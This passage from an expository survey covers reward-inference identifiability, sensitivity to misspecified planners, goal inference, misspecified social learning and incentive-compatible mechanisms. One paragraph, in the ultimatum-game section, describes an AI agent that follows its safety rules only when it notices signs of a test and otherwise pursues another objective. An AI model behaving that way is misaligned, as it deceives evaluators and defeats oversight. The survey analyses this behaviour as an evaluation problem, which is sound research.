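produces the same behaviour as R₁, where *s* is the current state and *s′* the next one. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour in a known environment identifies the reward function up to a term of this kind and no further, for a planner closely related to the Boltzmann-rational one. Analysts can pick one candidate by convention, as in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025). All the candidates rank courses of action in the same order, so the choice is harmless while the environment and the discounting stay as they were.

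### Wanting to win or wanting to lose

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know the planner either. Their observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so a shortage of data is not the problem. The observer has to split this behaviour into a planner and a reward function, and there are many ways to do it. For a chess player who plays well, they include these:

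| How the player chooses | What the player wants |
|---|---|
| Finds the best move for its goal | To win |
| Finds the worst move for its goal | To lose |
| Makes these particular moves whatever its goal | Nothing |
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | To make these particular moves |

All four players make identical moves in every game, so watching more games can't distinguish them. Every goal fits every behaviour, because the agent might have a planner that ignores its goal. Whatever an assistant does to help such an agent, some goal that fits the evidence makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

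When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. A program that searches for the lowest score is no longer than one that searches for the highest, and flipping the sign of a reward function adds almost nothing to the length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a player who wants to win from one who wants to lose but always chooses the moves least likely to achieve that.

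The last two rows of the table are also very simple, because they need little more than a description of the moves. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any split people would find sensible takes longer to describe, since it has to include which human habits are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of human planning would have to specify the size of this effect for each kind of good.

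This part of the argument is weaker. An explanation can contain more information than the behaviour it explains and still be the shortest way to generate that behaviour. For example, the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe also determine what would have happened if things had gone differently, yet they may well be the shortest description of what did happen. Similarly, the sensible split might be the simplest. Its mirror image would still be an alternative explanation, though, so the problem of the player who wants to lose remains.

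### How accurate the assumptions have to be

Nobody thinks a chess champion is trying to lose. If people mostly do what serves their goals, we can cross out the second row. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that observers need assumptions like this one, but argue that they can't come from watching behaviour. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want, and they hope that a few will be enough.

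Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the assumed planner an observer with unlimited data can tolerate. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner will find a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, even without knowing β, as long as the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. An observer who assumes a perfectly optimal agent has no such tolerance for error.

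So a fairly weak assumption is enough for agents whose most common choice is their best one, but it can fail for agents that regularly choose something worse. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person who walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because the one at the top is too far away for them to consider. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the top reward can't be much larger, when it could have any value. In tests on random decision problems and a driving task, assuming the wrong planner harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. The irrationality sometimes even helped when the observer knew what kind to expect.

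The observer also has to know how the agent discounts the future and how its actions change the environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that for the standard planners, an arbitrarily small error about either can make the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one. In 2022, they had presumed that small errors of this kind would do only limited damage.

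The bakery example shows how this can happen. Suppose the pedestrian's discount factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes it is 0.91. The observer can't rule out a reward function that gives a reward of 910 for entering the bakery and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving, because at 0.91 the two cancel. At 0.90 the discounted penalty is only 900, so the visit yields a gain of 10. An assistant that uses this reward function with the correct discount factor will send the pedestrian into the bakery for no reason. If the reward and penalty were both a hundred times larger, the same error of 0.01 would produce an imaginary gain of 1,000.

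Small errors about the behaviour itself can matter too. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 that prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 picks tea 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An observer who misjudges the frequency by half a percentage point can get the preference backwards. That mistake may do little harm to an agent that hardly cares which drink it gets, but it is large under the distance measure that Skalse and Abate use, because that measure does not depend on the overall scale of rewards.

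Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too can construct a tiny error in the assumed planner that leads to a huge error in the inferred reward, but only by giving the person a bias towards exactly the actions the observer happened to record. They also prove a reassuring bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between the real and assumed planners

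Here *c* is a positive constant, and the divergence measures how differently the two planners spread their choices over actions. The bound holds under strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive. Under this condition, a more accurate model of how people plan guarantees a smaller maximum error.

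Hong and colleagues' experiments fit the bound. They collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then inferred where the pilot was trying to land, first assuming near-optimal play and then mixing in more and more of the human behaviour. The estimate improved as the assumed planner became more like a human, and there was no sign that a small remaining error could ruin it.

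In each of these experiments, however, the observer had to find only one number, such as the position of the pad, and already knew that the pilot wanted to land on it. Skalse and Abate also object that the theory assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that it measures error by a distance that can be tiny between two opposite reward functions.

The two sets of results are compatible. Small errors about the planner have limited effect when the observer starts with a narrow and correct idea of what the agent might want. The worst cases require a much wider range of possible reward functions, including ones that give enormous rewards at a bakery door. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates might exclude such cases, but the observer then has to be sure that the true reward function is still among the candidates.

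### Leaving room for mistakes

Another approach is to assume a more lifelike planner. Alanqary and colleagues, who ran the maze experiment with the locked gems, assume that an agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, acts, and then plans again. It may also carry out an action it didn't intend, or briefly confuse its goal with a similar one. The observer doesn't know how far ahead the agent looked, so it averages over the plans the agent might have made:

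P(*a* | *g*) = Σ P(*a* | plan) × P(plan | *g*)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent in the maze who wants the red gem has a 40% chance of noticing the second locked door. If it notices, it wastes its key on the first door only by a slip, 5% of the time. If it doesn't, it opens the first door 95% of the time. It therefore opens the first door with probability 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.59. An agent that wants the yellow gem opens that door only by a slip, also 5% of the time. If both goals were equally likely at first, seeing the agent open the first door raises the probability that it wants the red gem from 50% to 0.59/0.64, or 92%. An observer who assumes that the agent always notices the second door would stay at 50%, because opening the first door would then be a slip under either goal.

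In a second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one trial it wanted "cower" but first built "cwoer". The 27 participants identified the word as soon as all the letters were stacked, and so did the program that allowed for confused goals. A program that assumed Boltzmann rationality gave "cower" and "power" equal weight until the agent corrected the spelling. Over all 16 trials, the full program's judgements correlated at 0.89 with the participants', with its settings fitted to each trial. Simpler programs did slightly better on some kinds of mistake. Alanqary and colleagues suspect that when a planning mistake costs only one or two moves, an observer can just as well treat it as a random slip.

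Allowing for more kinds of mistake also makes more goals fit the same behaviour. An agent that builds "cwoer" might have meant to spell "cwoer". The participants and the program could ignore this possibility only because the experimenters had given them the five words in advance.

### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

Researchers have recently studied, in theory, how much an observer can learn about an AI agent when either its goal or its beliefs are already known. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the observer knows the goal. In their example, an AI agent chooses between two treatments for a disease. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works and how the results were related to patients' blood pressure. If the patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level only 40% of them had before,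 the data don't show how the treatments would work at that level for the other 60%.

Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of causal beliefs that both fit the data perfectly. Under one, the agent expects treatment 1 to work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the other, it expects treatment 1 to work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An observer who has seen only the agent's earlier choices and their results can't tell which set it holds, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

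The observer can still work out that, in this example, the advantage the agent sees in treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and +0.8. Watching the agent in more environments narrows such ranges, sometimes enough to rule out a decision. Other questions stay open however long the observer watches. One definition calls a decision fair if the agent believes the result would have been just as good had the person belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is consistent with this belief, so behaviour alone can never show that an agent intends to be unfair in this sense.

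*Math for AI safety* (2026) reports a more favourable result by Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and David Abel. If an agent can pursue a large enough family of goals that take many steps, an algorithm can work out from the agent's choices how the agent expects the environment to respond to each action. For goals that chain *n* smaller goals together, the error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. But the method requires knowing which goal the agent is pursuing each time. When both the goal and the beliefs are unknown, behaviour can't reveal them, even in principle, without further assumptions.

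*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists assumptions under which experiments on behaviour could identify a goal. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments for the agent. The agent must maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to every new environment. Hardly any real agent will meet these conditions.

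According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and a successful attribution shows only that a formal description fits the system. This argument is most persuasive for cases like the four chess players, who would make the same moves in any game. Often, though, two goals that fit the evidence so far predict different behaviour in other situations, so it matters which one the agent has.

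### Refusing an unfair offer

In the ultimatum game, a Proposer offers a Responder a share of some money. If the Responder refuses, neither gets anything. A Responder who cared only about the money in this one game would accept any positive offer, but people often refuse low ones. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* compares two explanations. The Responder may dislike unfair treatment, or may expect to play again and want a reputation for refusing low offers.

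In Clifton's version, the money totals 1 and the Responder regards any offer below 0.4 as unfair. *F* is how much the Responder dislikes accepting an unfair offer, and *I* is how much it expects to gain later by refusing. It accepts an unfair offer *s* only if *s* − *F* is greater than *I*, so its choices depend only on the sum *F* + *I*. A Responder who mainly cares about fairness might have *F* = 0.15 and *I* = 0.05, and one who mainly cares about reputation might have *F* = 0.05 and *I* = 0.15. Both accept offers above 0.20 and refuse lower ones, so a Proposer could not tell which motive was stronger in either Responder, even after watching a million of their games.

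Now the Proposer meets one of them in a game that both know to be the last, so reputation no longer matters. The fairness-minded Responder accepts anything above 0.15, and the reputation-minded one anything above 0.05. If the Proposer offers slightly more than 0.15, it keeps about 0.85 for certain. If it offers slightly more than 0.05, it keeps about 0.95 when the Responder is reputation-minded and nothing otherwise. The lower offer has the higher expected payoff if the Proposer thinks the probability that the Responder is reputation-minded is more than 0.85/0.95, or about 89%.

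In Clifton's example, the Proposer is 90% confident that the Responder is not the fairness-minded type. The Responder is that type and refuses the offer, so both get nothing. Clifton admits to choosing a starting belief that would produce a bad outcome, and with even odds the Proposer would have made the safe offer. But no number of earlier games could have corrected the Proposer's mistaken belief. Clifton therefore recommends choosing an agent's initial beliefs about others carefully, and having the agent weigh all the explanations that fit the data when it decides.

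Watching the Responder in a one-off game with somebody else may not reveal its motive to the Proposer, because a reputation-minded Responder who knows that someone is watching has a reason to hide it. Suppose it is offered 0.10. Accepting is worth 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 to it, but would show that it doesn't much mind unfairness, and later Proposers would then offer it barely more than 0.05 in a final game. If it refuses, they remain in doubt, and will offer slightly more than 0.15 unless they are at least 89% sure that it cares mainly about reputation. That offer is worth about 0.10 to it, so a single later game of this kind more than makes up for the 0.05 it lost by refusing.

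If reputation-minded Responders reason like this, they act like fairness-minded ones even in one-off games, as long as someone is watching. Game theorists call this pooling. The onlooker then can't infer a Responder's motive from a refusal. The test works only if the Responder is convinced that nobody will connect its choice with its later games. Experiments with people try to ensure this by keeping the players anonymous.

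*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in safety tests of AI agents. One agent always follows its safety rules, while another follows them only when it notices a sign of a test, such as a particular opening to the prompt, and otherwise pursues a different objective. Both behave identically in every test that carries the sign, so evaluators can't tell them apart by running more such tests.

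## How another agent's forecasting errors enter one's own beliefs

An agent that inherits another's mistake ends up with a wrong belief about the rest of the world, which need not happen when it only misjudges the other's goals. A's estimate for the bridge was wrong because A learned from B's detour and assumed that B had good evidence. But agents can also inherit errors from others whose evidence and reasoning they understand perfectly.

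### A herd of careful reasoners

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this happens when people choose one after another. Suppose travellers reach the river one at a time. The bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and each traveller has a private forecast that is right two times in three. Each sees whether the earlier travellers crossed or detoured, but not their forecasts or how their trips ended. A traveller who finds both states equally likely tosses a coin. Everyone knows these rules.

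Say the bridge is open.

1. The first traveller follows their own forecast, and so detours with probability 1/3.
2. The second works out the first one's forecast from the detour. If the second forecast also says "closed", the second traveller detours. If it says "open", the two forecasts cancel out and the coin decides.
3. The third sees two detours, and detours even with a forecast that says "open". That forecast cancels the first traveller's. The second detour is still some evidence of closure, because a traveller with a "closed" forecast would certainly have made it and one with an "open" forecast would have made it only half the time. The probability of closure comes to 5/9.
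4. The fourth knows that the third would have detoured whatever their forecast, so learns nothing from the third detour and is in the same position as the third traveller was. So is everyone after that.

This is an information cascade. The chance that the first two travellers start a wrong one is

1/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/9

where the second term covers a second traveller who has the right forecast but loses the coin toss. By the same reasoning, a correct cascade starts with probability 5/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases the first two choices differ, their information cancels out, and the third traveller starts afresh. The probability *w* that the herd is wrong in the end therefore satisfies *w* = 2/9 + (2/9)*w*, which gives *w* = 2/7, or about 29%.

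A traveller with only a private forecast would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching an endless line of predecessors hardly improves accuracy. If the travellers could pool their forecasts, the majority of the first 101 would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The cascade starts quickly. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten travellers is (2/9)⁵, about 0.05%.

Nobody in the herd is overconfident. The thousandth traveller knows that nearly all the others were copying. Before looking at their own forecast, they give the herd a 5/7 chance of being right, which is exactly how often such herds are right. The problem is that travellers who copy stop revealing their forecasts.

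The herd is also easy to break. If a public forecast no more accurate than the private ones contradicts the herd, the odds that the herd is right fall from 5:2 to 5:4. A traveller whose own forecast also contradicts the herd then puts the odds at 5:8 and breaks away. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why fashions can change abruptly.

### Slightly wrong about other people's tastes

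Travellers who forgot that the others were copying would count ten detours as ten independent forecasts and put the odds of closure at 1,024 to 1, when the correct odds are 5 to 2. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, showed that even tiny mistakes about other people can badly distort beliefs.

In their model, a large population wants to learn an unknown fact, such as the quality of a new product. Each person gets one private signal at the start, then meets another person at random in every period and sees which of two actions that person takes, such as recommending the product or not. The action depends on the person's beliefs and tastes (their "type"). Tastes vary enough that actions always carry information, so there are no cascades. If everyone knows how tastes are distributed, everyone eventually learns the truth.

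The simplest failure involves fake recommendations. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a product's quality can run from 0 to 1 and is actually 0.30. 10% of people are paid to recommend the product, but the public thinks the share is 9%. The rest differ in how demanding they are, so if they all believe the quality is *q*, a share *q* of them recommend it.

Frick and colleagues first analyse a simplified version in which everybody sees the exact share of recommenders in each round. If people start with the right belief, 0.30, the share is

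0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.370

but they expected 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.30 = 0.363. The product seems slightly more popular than it should be, so they raise their estimate to (0.370 − 0.09)/0.91, or about 0.308. Genuine customers now recommend it a little more often, and the share rises to 0.377. People expected 0.370, so they raise their estimate again. The belief reaches 0.65 after 63 rounds and 0.99 after 400. In the full model, where people meet one at a time and weigh each meeting against all earlier ones, beliefs move more slowly but end up in the same place.

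A belief can last only if the share it leads people to expect is the share they see:

0.09 + 0.91*q* = 0.10 + 0.90*q*

The only solution is *q* = 1, the highest possible quality. The true quality does not appear in the equation, so the solution is the same for a terrible product as for a good one. If people had the share of fakes right, the two sides of the equation would be identical and any belief could last, so the private signals at the start would determine which one did. Misperceiving that share by one percentage point leaves *q* = 1 as the only belief that can last. Once people hold it, everybody recommends the product, as everybody expects, so they see no sign of a mistake.

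Frick and colleagues prove that, for any true distribution of tastes and any given quality, some arbitrarily small misperception of that distribution will make everyone certain of that quality, whatever the real one is. Cascades can't do this, because rational agents with a correct model can't be guaranteed to all become certain of the same answer regardless of whether it is true.

If people overestimate the share of fakes, they end up certain that the product is as bad as it could be. If they think tastes are more alike than they are, a mild form of projection, they all settle on the same middling estimate of its quality.

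### The best of the wrong explanations

The shoppers kept moving to whichever quality best explained what they saw, given an assumption they never questioned. In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk showed that Bayesian learners with a misspecified model, one that rules out the truth, generally do the same, moving to the hypothesis that fits best among those the model allows.

The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If outcomes *y* really occur with probabilities *p*(*y*) and a hypothesis gives them probabilities *h*(*y*), it is

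*K* = Σ *p*(*y*) × ln[*p*(*y*)/*h*(*y*)]

and a smaller *K* means a better fit. Suppose B crosses the bridge on 60% of days, and A considers only two hypotheses, 50% and 80%. Their divergences are 0.020 and 0.105. The difference, 0.085, is the average rate per day at which the logarithm of the odds shifts towards 50%. After 100 days with 60 crossings, A finds 50% about 4,700 times as likely as 80%, if it started with even odds. A is then nearly certain of something false.

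An agent's actions often affect which data it sees, and so which hypothesis fits best. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a steady state for this situation. Each player's strategy must be optimal given the player's belief, and the belief must put all its weight on the hypotheses that best fit the data the strategies produce. In a Nash equilibrium, beliefs must instead be correct.

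One example is an instructor who misunderstands a student. The student's performances are independent random draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and nothing the instructor says affects them. The instructor believes that each performance equals the previous one plus an effect of praise or criticism. If the instructor criticises every below-average performance, those performances average −0.80 and the ones that follow average 0, so criticism seems to add 0.80. If the instructor also praises every above-average performance, praise seems to subtract 0.80 for the same reason.

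The instructor now has a reason to criticise fairly good performances too, and only the damage to their reputation from criticising good work holds them back. If that penalty is 2 for each standard deviation by which a performance exceeds the average, then in the steady state the instructor criticises every performance less than 0.88 standard deviations above the average, or about 81% of them. Criticism then seems to improve the next performance by 0.33 standard deviations, and praise seems to worsen it by 1.43. Both figures match the averages the instructor sees, even though neither criticism nor praise has any effect.

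In another example, no single action can be a steady state. A monopolist with no costs can charge 2 or 10, and would sell 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. It thinks sales fall in a straight line, *a* − *b* × price, but it considers only values of *a* from 33 to 40 and of *b* from 3 to 3.5. The true line has *a* = 42 and *b* = 4. If the monopolist always charged 2, its best fit would be *a* = 40 and *b* = 3. It would then expect to sell 10 units at the high price, for a revenue of 100 rather than the 68 it was earning, and would switch. If it always charged 10, it would earn 20, conclude that the low price would bring in at least 53, and switch back. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 out of 36 cases and 10 in the rest, and believes that either price brings in 66.7 on average. Its average revenue is indeed 66.7, but it would earn 68 by always charging 2.

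Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players' behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. But players may never reach a particular equilibrium.

### Being wrong about the other's error

The shoppers in the fake-recommender example were all wrong in the same way, and each knew what the others believed. In real groups, members often have different biases and don't know it. In *Misspecified Bayesian Learning by Strategic Players* (2021), Murooka and Yamamoto use the term higher-order misspecification for a player's bias about the other player's bias, and so on. They study it in a teamwork game in *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others* (2025).

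Two partners repeatedly work on a project. In each round, each chooses how much to shirk, *x*, and both see the output

*y* = *a* − θ(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + noise

Here *a* is the team's ability and θ is how much shirking hurts the project. The true θ is 0.8, but the partners know only that it lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Neither sees how much the other shirks. A partner's payoff is *y* + *x* − *x*²/2, so each partner does best to shirk by 1 minus their estimate of θ. If they knew θ, each would shirk by 0.2.

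Partner 1 is right about the team's ability, while Partner 2 overrates it slightly, say by 0.001. Each also projects, assuming that the other sees everything the same way. In the first round they both shirk by 0.2, and output is *a* − 0.32 on average. Partner 1 correctly infers that θ is 0.32/0.40 = 0.80. Partner 2 expected 0.001 more output and attributes the whole shortfall to shirking, inferring that θ is 0.321/0.40, or about 0.803, a difference that would be harmless if it stayed that small.

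Now suppose that the estimates have drifted to 0.79 and 0.81. Partner 1 shirks 0.21 and partner 2 shirks 0.19, which again gives an average output of *a* − 0.32. (Partner 2's bias is too small to matter in this step.)

| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about θ | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Own shirking | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Total shirking it assumes | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Output it expects | *a* − 0.332 | *a* − 0.308 |
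| Value of θ that would explain the actual output | 0.32/0.42 ≈ 0.76 | 0.32/0.38 ≈ 0.84 |

Partner 1 thinks the other is also shirking 0.21, sees more output than expected, and concludes that shirking does even less harm. Partner 2 sees less than expected and concludes that it does more. Their beliefs differed by 0.02, but their readings of the new evidence differ by 0.08. Each partner's belief is roughly an average of all such readings, so the gap keeps growing. While the gap is small, it grows about a thousandfold when the number of rounds increases tenfold.

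A steady state close to the truth exists, but Murooka and Yamamoto prove that the partners' beliefs end up at opposite extremes with probability one, however small the overconfidence is. One partner ends up at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. A generalised version of the result covers partners who only slightly overestimate how similar their views are. Learning fails because the partners' biases differ and they do not recognise the difference. If both have exactly the same bias, they learn θ almost correctly, because each is right to assume that the other thinks alike. They also learn it almost correctly if their biases differ but are common knowledge.

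At the extremes, partner 1 might shirk 0.3 and expect an output of *a* − 0.42, while partner 2 shirks 0.1 and expects about *a* − 0.18. Output still averages *a* − 0.32, so both keep being surprised. Murooka and Yamamoto concede that such players might eventually revise their models, and they emphasize the failure of beliefs to stay near the truth more than where beliefs end up. But the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so partner 1 would need about 400 rounds before the average surprise of 0.10 reached two standard errors.

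The result applies only to two-player games with a noisy public outcome, where a belief about the unknown quantity has a direct effect on the expected outcome and a larger indirect effect in the opposite direction. In the teamwork game, raising the estimate of θ by 0.01 directly lowers expected output by 0.004. But partners who believed the higher estimate would each shirk 0.01 less, which raises expected output by 0.016, four times as much. Murooka and Yamamoto calculate that this ratio of indirect to direct effect is 1.62 for a version in which the partners' efforts are substitutes and 3 for a contest between rivals. In a market with two competing producers, the ratio exceeds 1, as the result requires, only if each extra unit costs less to make than the one before. In the abstract of their August 2026 revision, Murooka and Yamamoto now state that the result holds for "a class of games".

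Even if partner 1 is fully rational and knows exactly how partner 2 thinks, under a similar condition there is still no chance that both settle near the truth, because partner 2 continues to misjudge what partner 1 is doing.

### When small errors stay small

Most learners get some evidence that doesn't depend on other people's beliefs. In the product example, people had one private signal and then relied on each other. Frick and colleagues show that if people also tried the product themselves in every period, small misperceptions would lead only to small errors. The evidence has to be reasonably informative, though, because if it is weak enough, beliefs still end up almost as far from the truth as before. Regular feedback is also not a complete safeguard, since the partners in Murooka and Yamamoto's game see informative output in every round and still go wrong.

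Having few possibilities to choose between also helps. Suppose the shoppers know that the quality is either 0.30 or 0.70. They see 37.0% of people recommending the product, when they would expect 36.3% at the lower quality and 72.7% at the higher. The lower quality fits much better, so they keep their correct belief of 0.30. They also do so if the possible qualities are 0.10 apart, but if they are 0.01 apart, the shoppers' belief climbs from 0.30 to 0.55 before it stops. Frick and colleagues suggest that a central bank or consumer agency might therefore do better to publish vague information, even when it has precise figures.

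Suppose some shoppers know the real share of fakes and exactly how many others have it wrong. These shoppers learn the true quality, and their behaviour then depends on it, which keeps everyone else approximately right if the misperception is small. Any fraction of such shoppers is enough, though a smaller fraction can offset only a smaller misperception. But if they are even slightly wrong about how many others are mistaken, the whole population can again become certain of something false. This is an error in a second-order belief, because these shoppers know the facts about tastes and misjudge only what others believe.

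The order in which people learn also matters. Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser found that, in a general model where people act one after another, as the travellers did, people still learn correctly despite many kinds of small misperception. Frick and colleagues attribute the difference to an assumption that keeps beliefs tied to the true state, and say that sequential learning can also be fragile without it. Stopping early can also limit the damage to a group. After ten rounds, the shoppers' estimate has reached only 0.37.

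### When the wrong model earns more

A wrong belief doesn't necessarily lower its holder's payoff. If partner 1 ends up as the optimist in the teamwork game, partner 1 shirks more, partner 2 shirks less, and output stays the same. Partner 1's payoff is then 0.075 higher than if both had known the truth, and partner 2's is 0.085 lower.

*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) studies whether a wrong model can spread through a population that starts out with the correct one. The paper assumes that a model spreads if the agents who hold it earn more. In its main example, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If the price is 13 minus total output and each unit costs 1 to make, two firms that understand this each make 4 units, sell them at 5, and earn a profit of 16.

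A newcomer believes that each extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5, so it produces more. A correctly informed rival knows how this kind of firm behaves and cuts back. They settle at 6 units for the newcomer and 3 for the rival, at a price of 4. The newcomer earns 18 and the rival 9. The newcomer's belief also fits its data, because it concludes that the price would be 8.5 if nobody produced anything, and 8.5 − 0.5 × 9 equals the observed price of 4.

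The error works like a commitment because the newcomer really does want to make 6 units. A firm that knew the truth would also like its rival to expect 6, but once the rival had cut back to 3, it would be tempted to make only 4.5. The wrong belief that the price depends only on one's own output has the same effect, and He and Libgober compare that belief to an illusion of control.

The advantage shrinks as the wrong model spreads. If every firm held the newcomer's model, each would make 4.8 units and earn about 11.5, well below the original 16. A lone firm with the correct model would earn only about 10.2, because its rivals would overproduce. The wrong model can therefore take over and persist even though every firm is worse off.

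The advantage depends on the rival knowing which kind of firm it faces. If firms can't tell the two groups apart, each must choose a single output against the same mix of rivals. Firms with the correct model then choose the best output, so no wrong model can do better. To be sure of beating the correct model, a wrong model must also rule out something true. If it only adds false possibilities to the correct ones, its holders may learn the truth and behave like everyone else.

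Learning can make a wrong model more competitive. He and Libgober show that in some environments, no fixed false belief can do better than the correct model in every market, but a wrong model whose holders still learn from data can, because they adapt to their market. Their data also depend on whom they play. A wrong model may do worse than the correct one while it is rare but better once it is common, because its holders draw more profitable conclusions from playing each other.

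*Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), an earlier version of this work, connects the misjudged price to projection. In its model, each firm has private information about demand. A firm that overestimates how closely its rival's information matches its own concludes that the price responds less to output than it does, and a firm that underestimates the match makes the opposite error.

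### Players who doubt their own models

All these learners are sure that one of their hypotheses is true. Formenti's master's thesis, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (August 2026), studies players who suspect that all their hypotheses are false.

Formenti separates three kinds of uncertainty. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance B will help with a project. If A trusts that figure, it faces only risk. If A thinks the figure could be 70%, 80% or 90%, but is sure one of them is right, it also faces ambiguity. If A worries that none of them is right, it faces possible misspecification.

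One way to act on this last worry is to consider every other probability as well, with a penalty that grows with its distance from the original figure. Say the project pays A 10 if B helps and 0 otherwise, and A could have a sure 7 instead. At 80%, the project is worth 8 and A should go ahead. A cautious A instead values the project at the minimum over *p* of

10*p* + λ*K*(*p*)

where *K*(*p*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *p* from the original 80% and λ measures A's trust in its model. With λ = 20, the value is about 7.6 and A still goes ahead. With λ = 5, it is about 5.9 and A takes the sure 7.

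In Formenti's steady state, players choose in this cautious way, and what they observe never refutes their initial hypotheses. A Nash equilibrium in which players randomise may not be a steady state of this kind. A player who randomises must be indifferent between two actions, and doubt about the model tends to favour the action whose payoff depends less on what the other player does. Formenti therefore defines a stricter Nash equilibrium, in which every action the players use stays optimal for a cautious player, and proves that such an equilibrium exists under a continuity condition.

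Better feedback about what the others did shrinks the set of possible steady states because it refutes more hypotheses. Greater caution doesn't consistently shrink that set. Caution protects A against a wrong estimate of B, but it doesn't identify the missing hypothesis, so A still needs evidence from outside its model to find a better estimate.

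## Incentive compatibility: rules under which a wrong model of others does less harm

So far the players have had to accept the rules they were given. Someone who writes the rules, such as an auctioneer or a school authority, can sometimes design them so that a player does well without a good model of the others. Economists call a set of rules like this a mechanism.

### One bidder, two auctions

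Suppose a bidder values a painting at 0.8 and faces one rival. In a first-price auction, both hand in sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. The bidder thinks the rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of *b* in that range wins with probability *b*/0.5. The expected profit is

(0.8 − *b*) × *b*/0.5

which is largest at *b* = 0.4, where it comes to 0.32. In fact, the rival's bid is uniform between 0 and 0.25. The bid of 0.4 is then certain to win and earns 0.40, but a bid of 0.25 would also have been certain to win and would have earned 0.55. The wrong model of the rival cost the bidder 0.15, more than a quarter of what it could have made.

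In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins but pays the other's bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 0.8 and the rival bids *r*. If *r* is below 0.8, the bidder wants to win, and a bid of 0.8 wins at a price of *r*. Bidding higher changes nothing, and bidding lower risks losing. If *r* is above 0.8, the bidder wants to lose, and a bid of 0.8 loses. So 0.8 is the best bid whatever the bidder believes about the rival.

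The rival will probably also bid differently in the two auctions. If it bids half its value in the first-price auction and its full value in the second-price one, its values really run from 0 to 0.5. In the second-price auction, our bidder then wins for certain, pays 0.25 on average and earns 0.55 on average. Our bidder expected to earn 0.32 because it thought the rival's values ran from 0 to 1, but this false belief did it no harm.

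William Vickrey, who analysed this auction in 1961, noted that bidders need only work out what the item is worth to them, "at a considerable saving in mental strain". Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, adds that bidders gain nothing by spying on rivals, and that the outcome does not depend sensitively on anyone's higher-order beliefs.

### Two standards of truthfulness

In a direct mechanism, each player reports its type, which in these auctions is its value. The mechanism is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible*, or strategy-proof, if reporting truthfully does at least as well as any other report, whatever the others report. It is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if reporting truthfully does best on average, given the player's beliefs about the others' types and assuming that they report truthfully. A player therefore needs correct beliefs about the others in a Bayesian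 mechanism but not in a strategy-proof one.

The revelation principle is that we lose nothing by considering only mechanisms in which people report their types. Given any mechanism and any equilibrium of it, we can give each player a proxy that plays the player's equilibrium strategy for whatever type the player reports. If a player could gain by lying to the proxy, the player could also have gained by changing strategy in the original game, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

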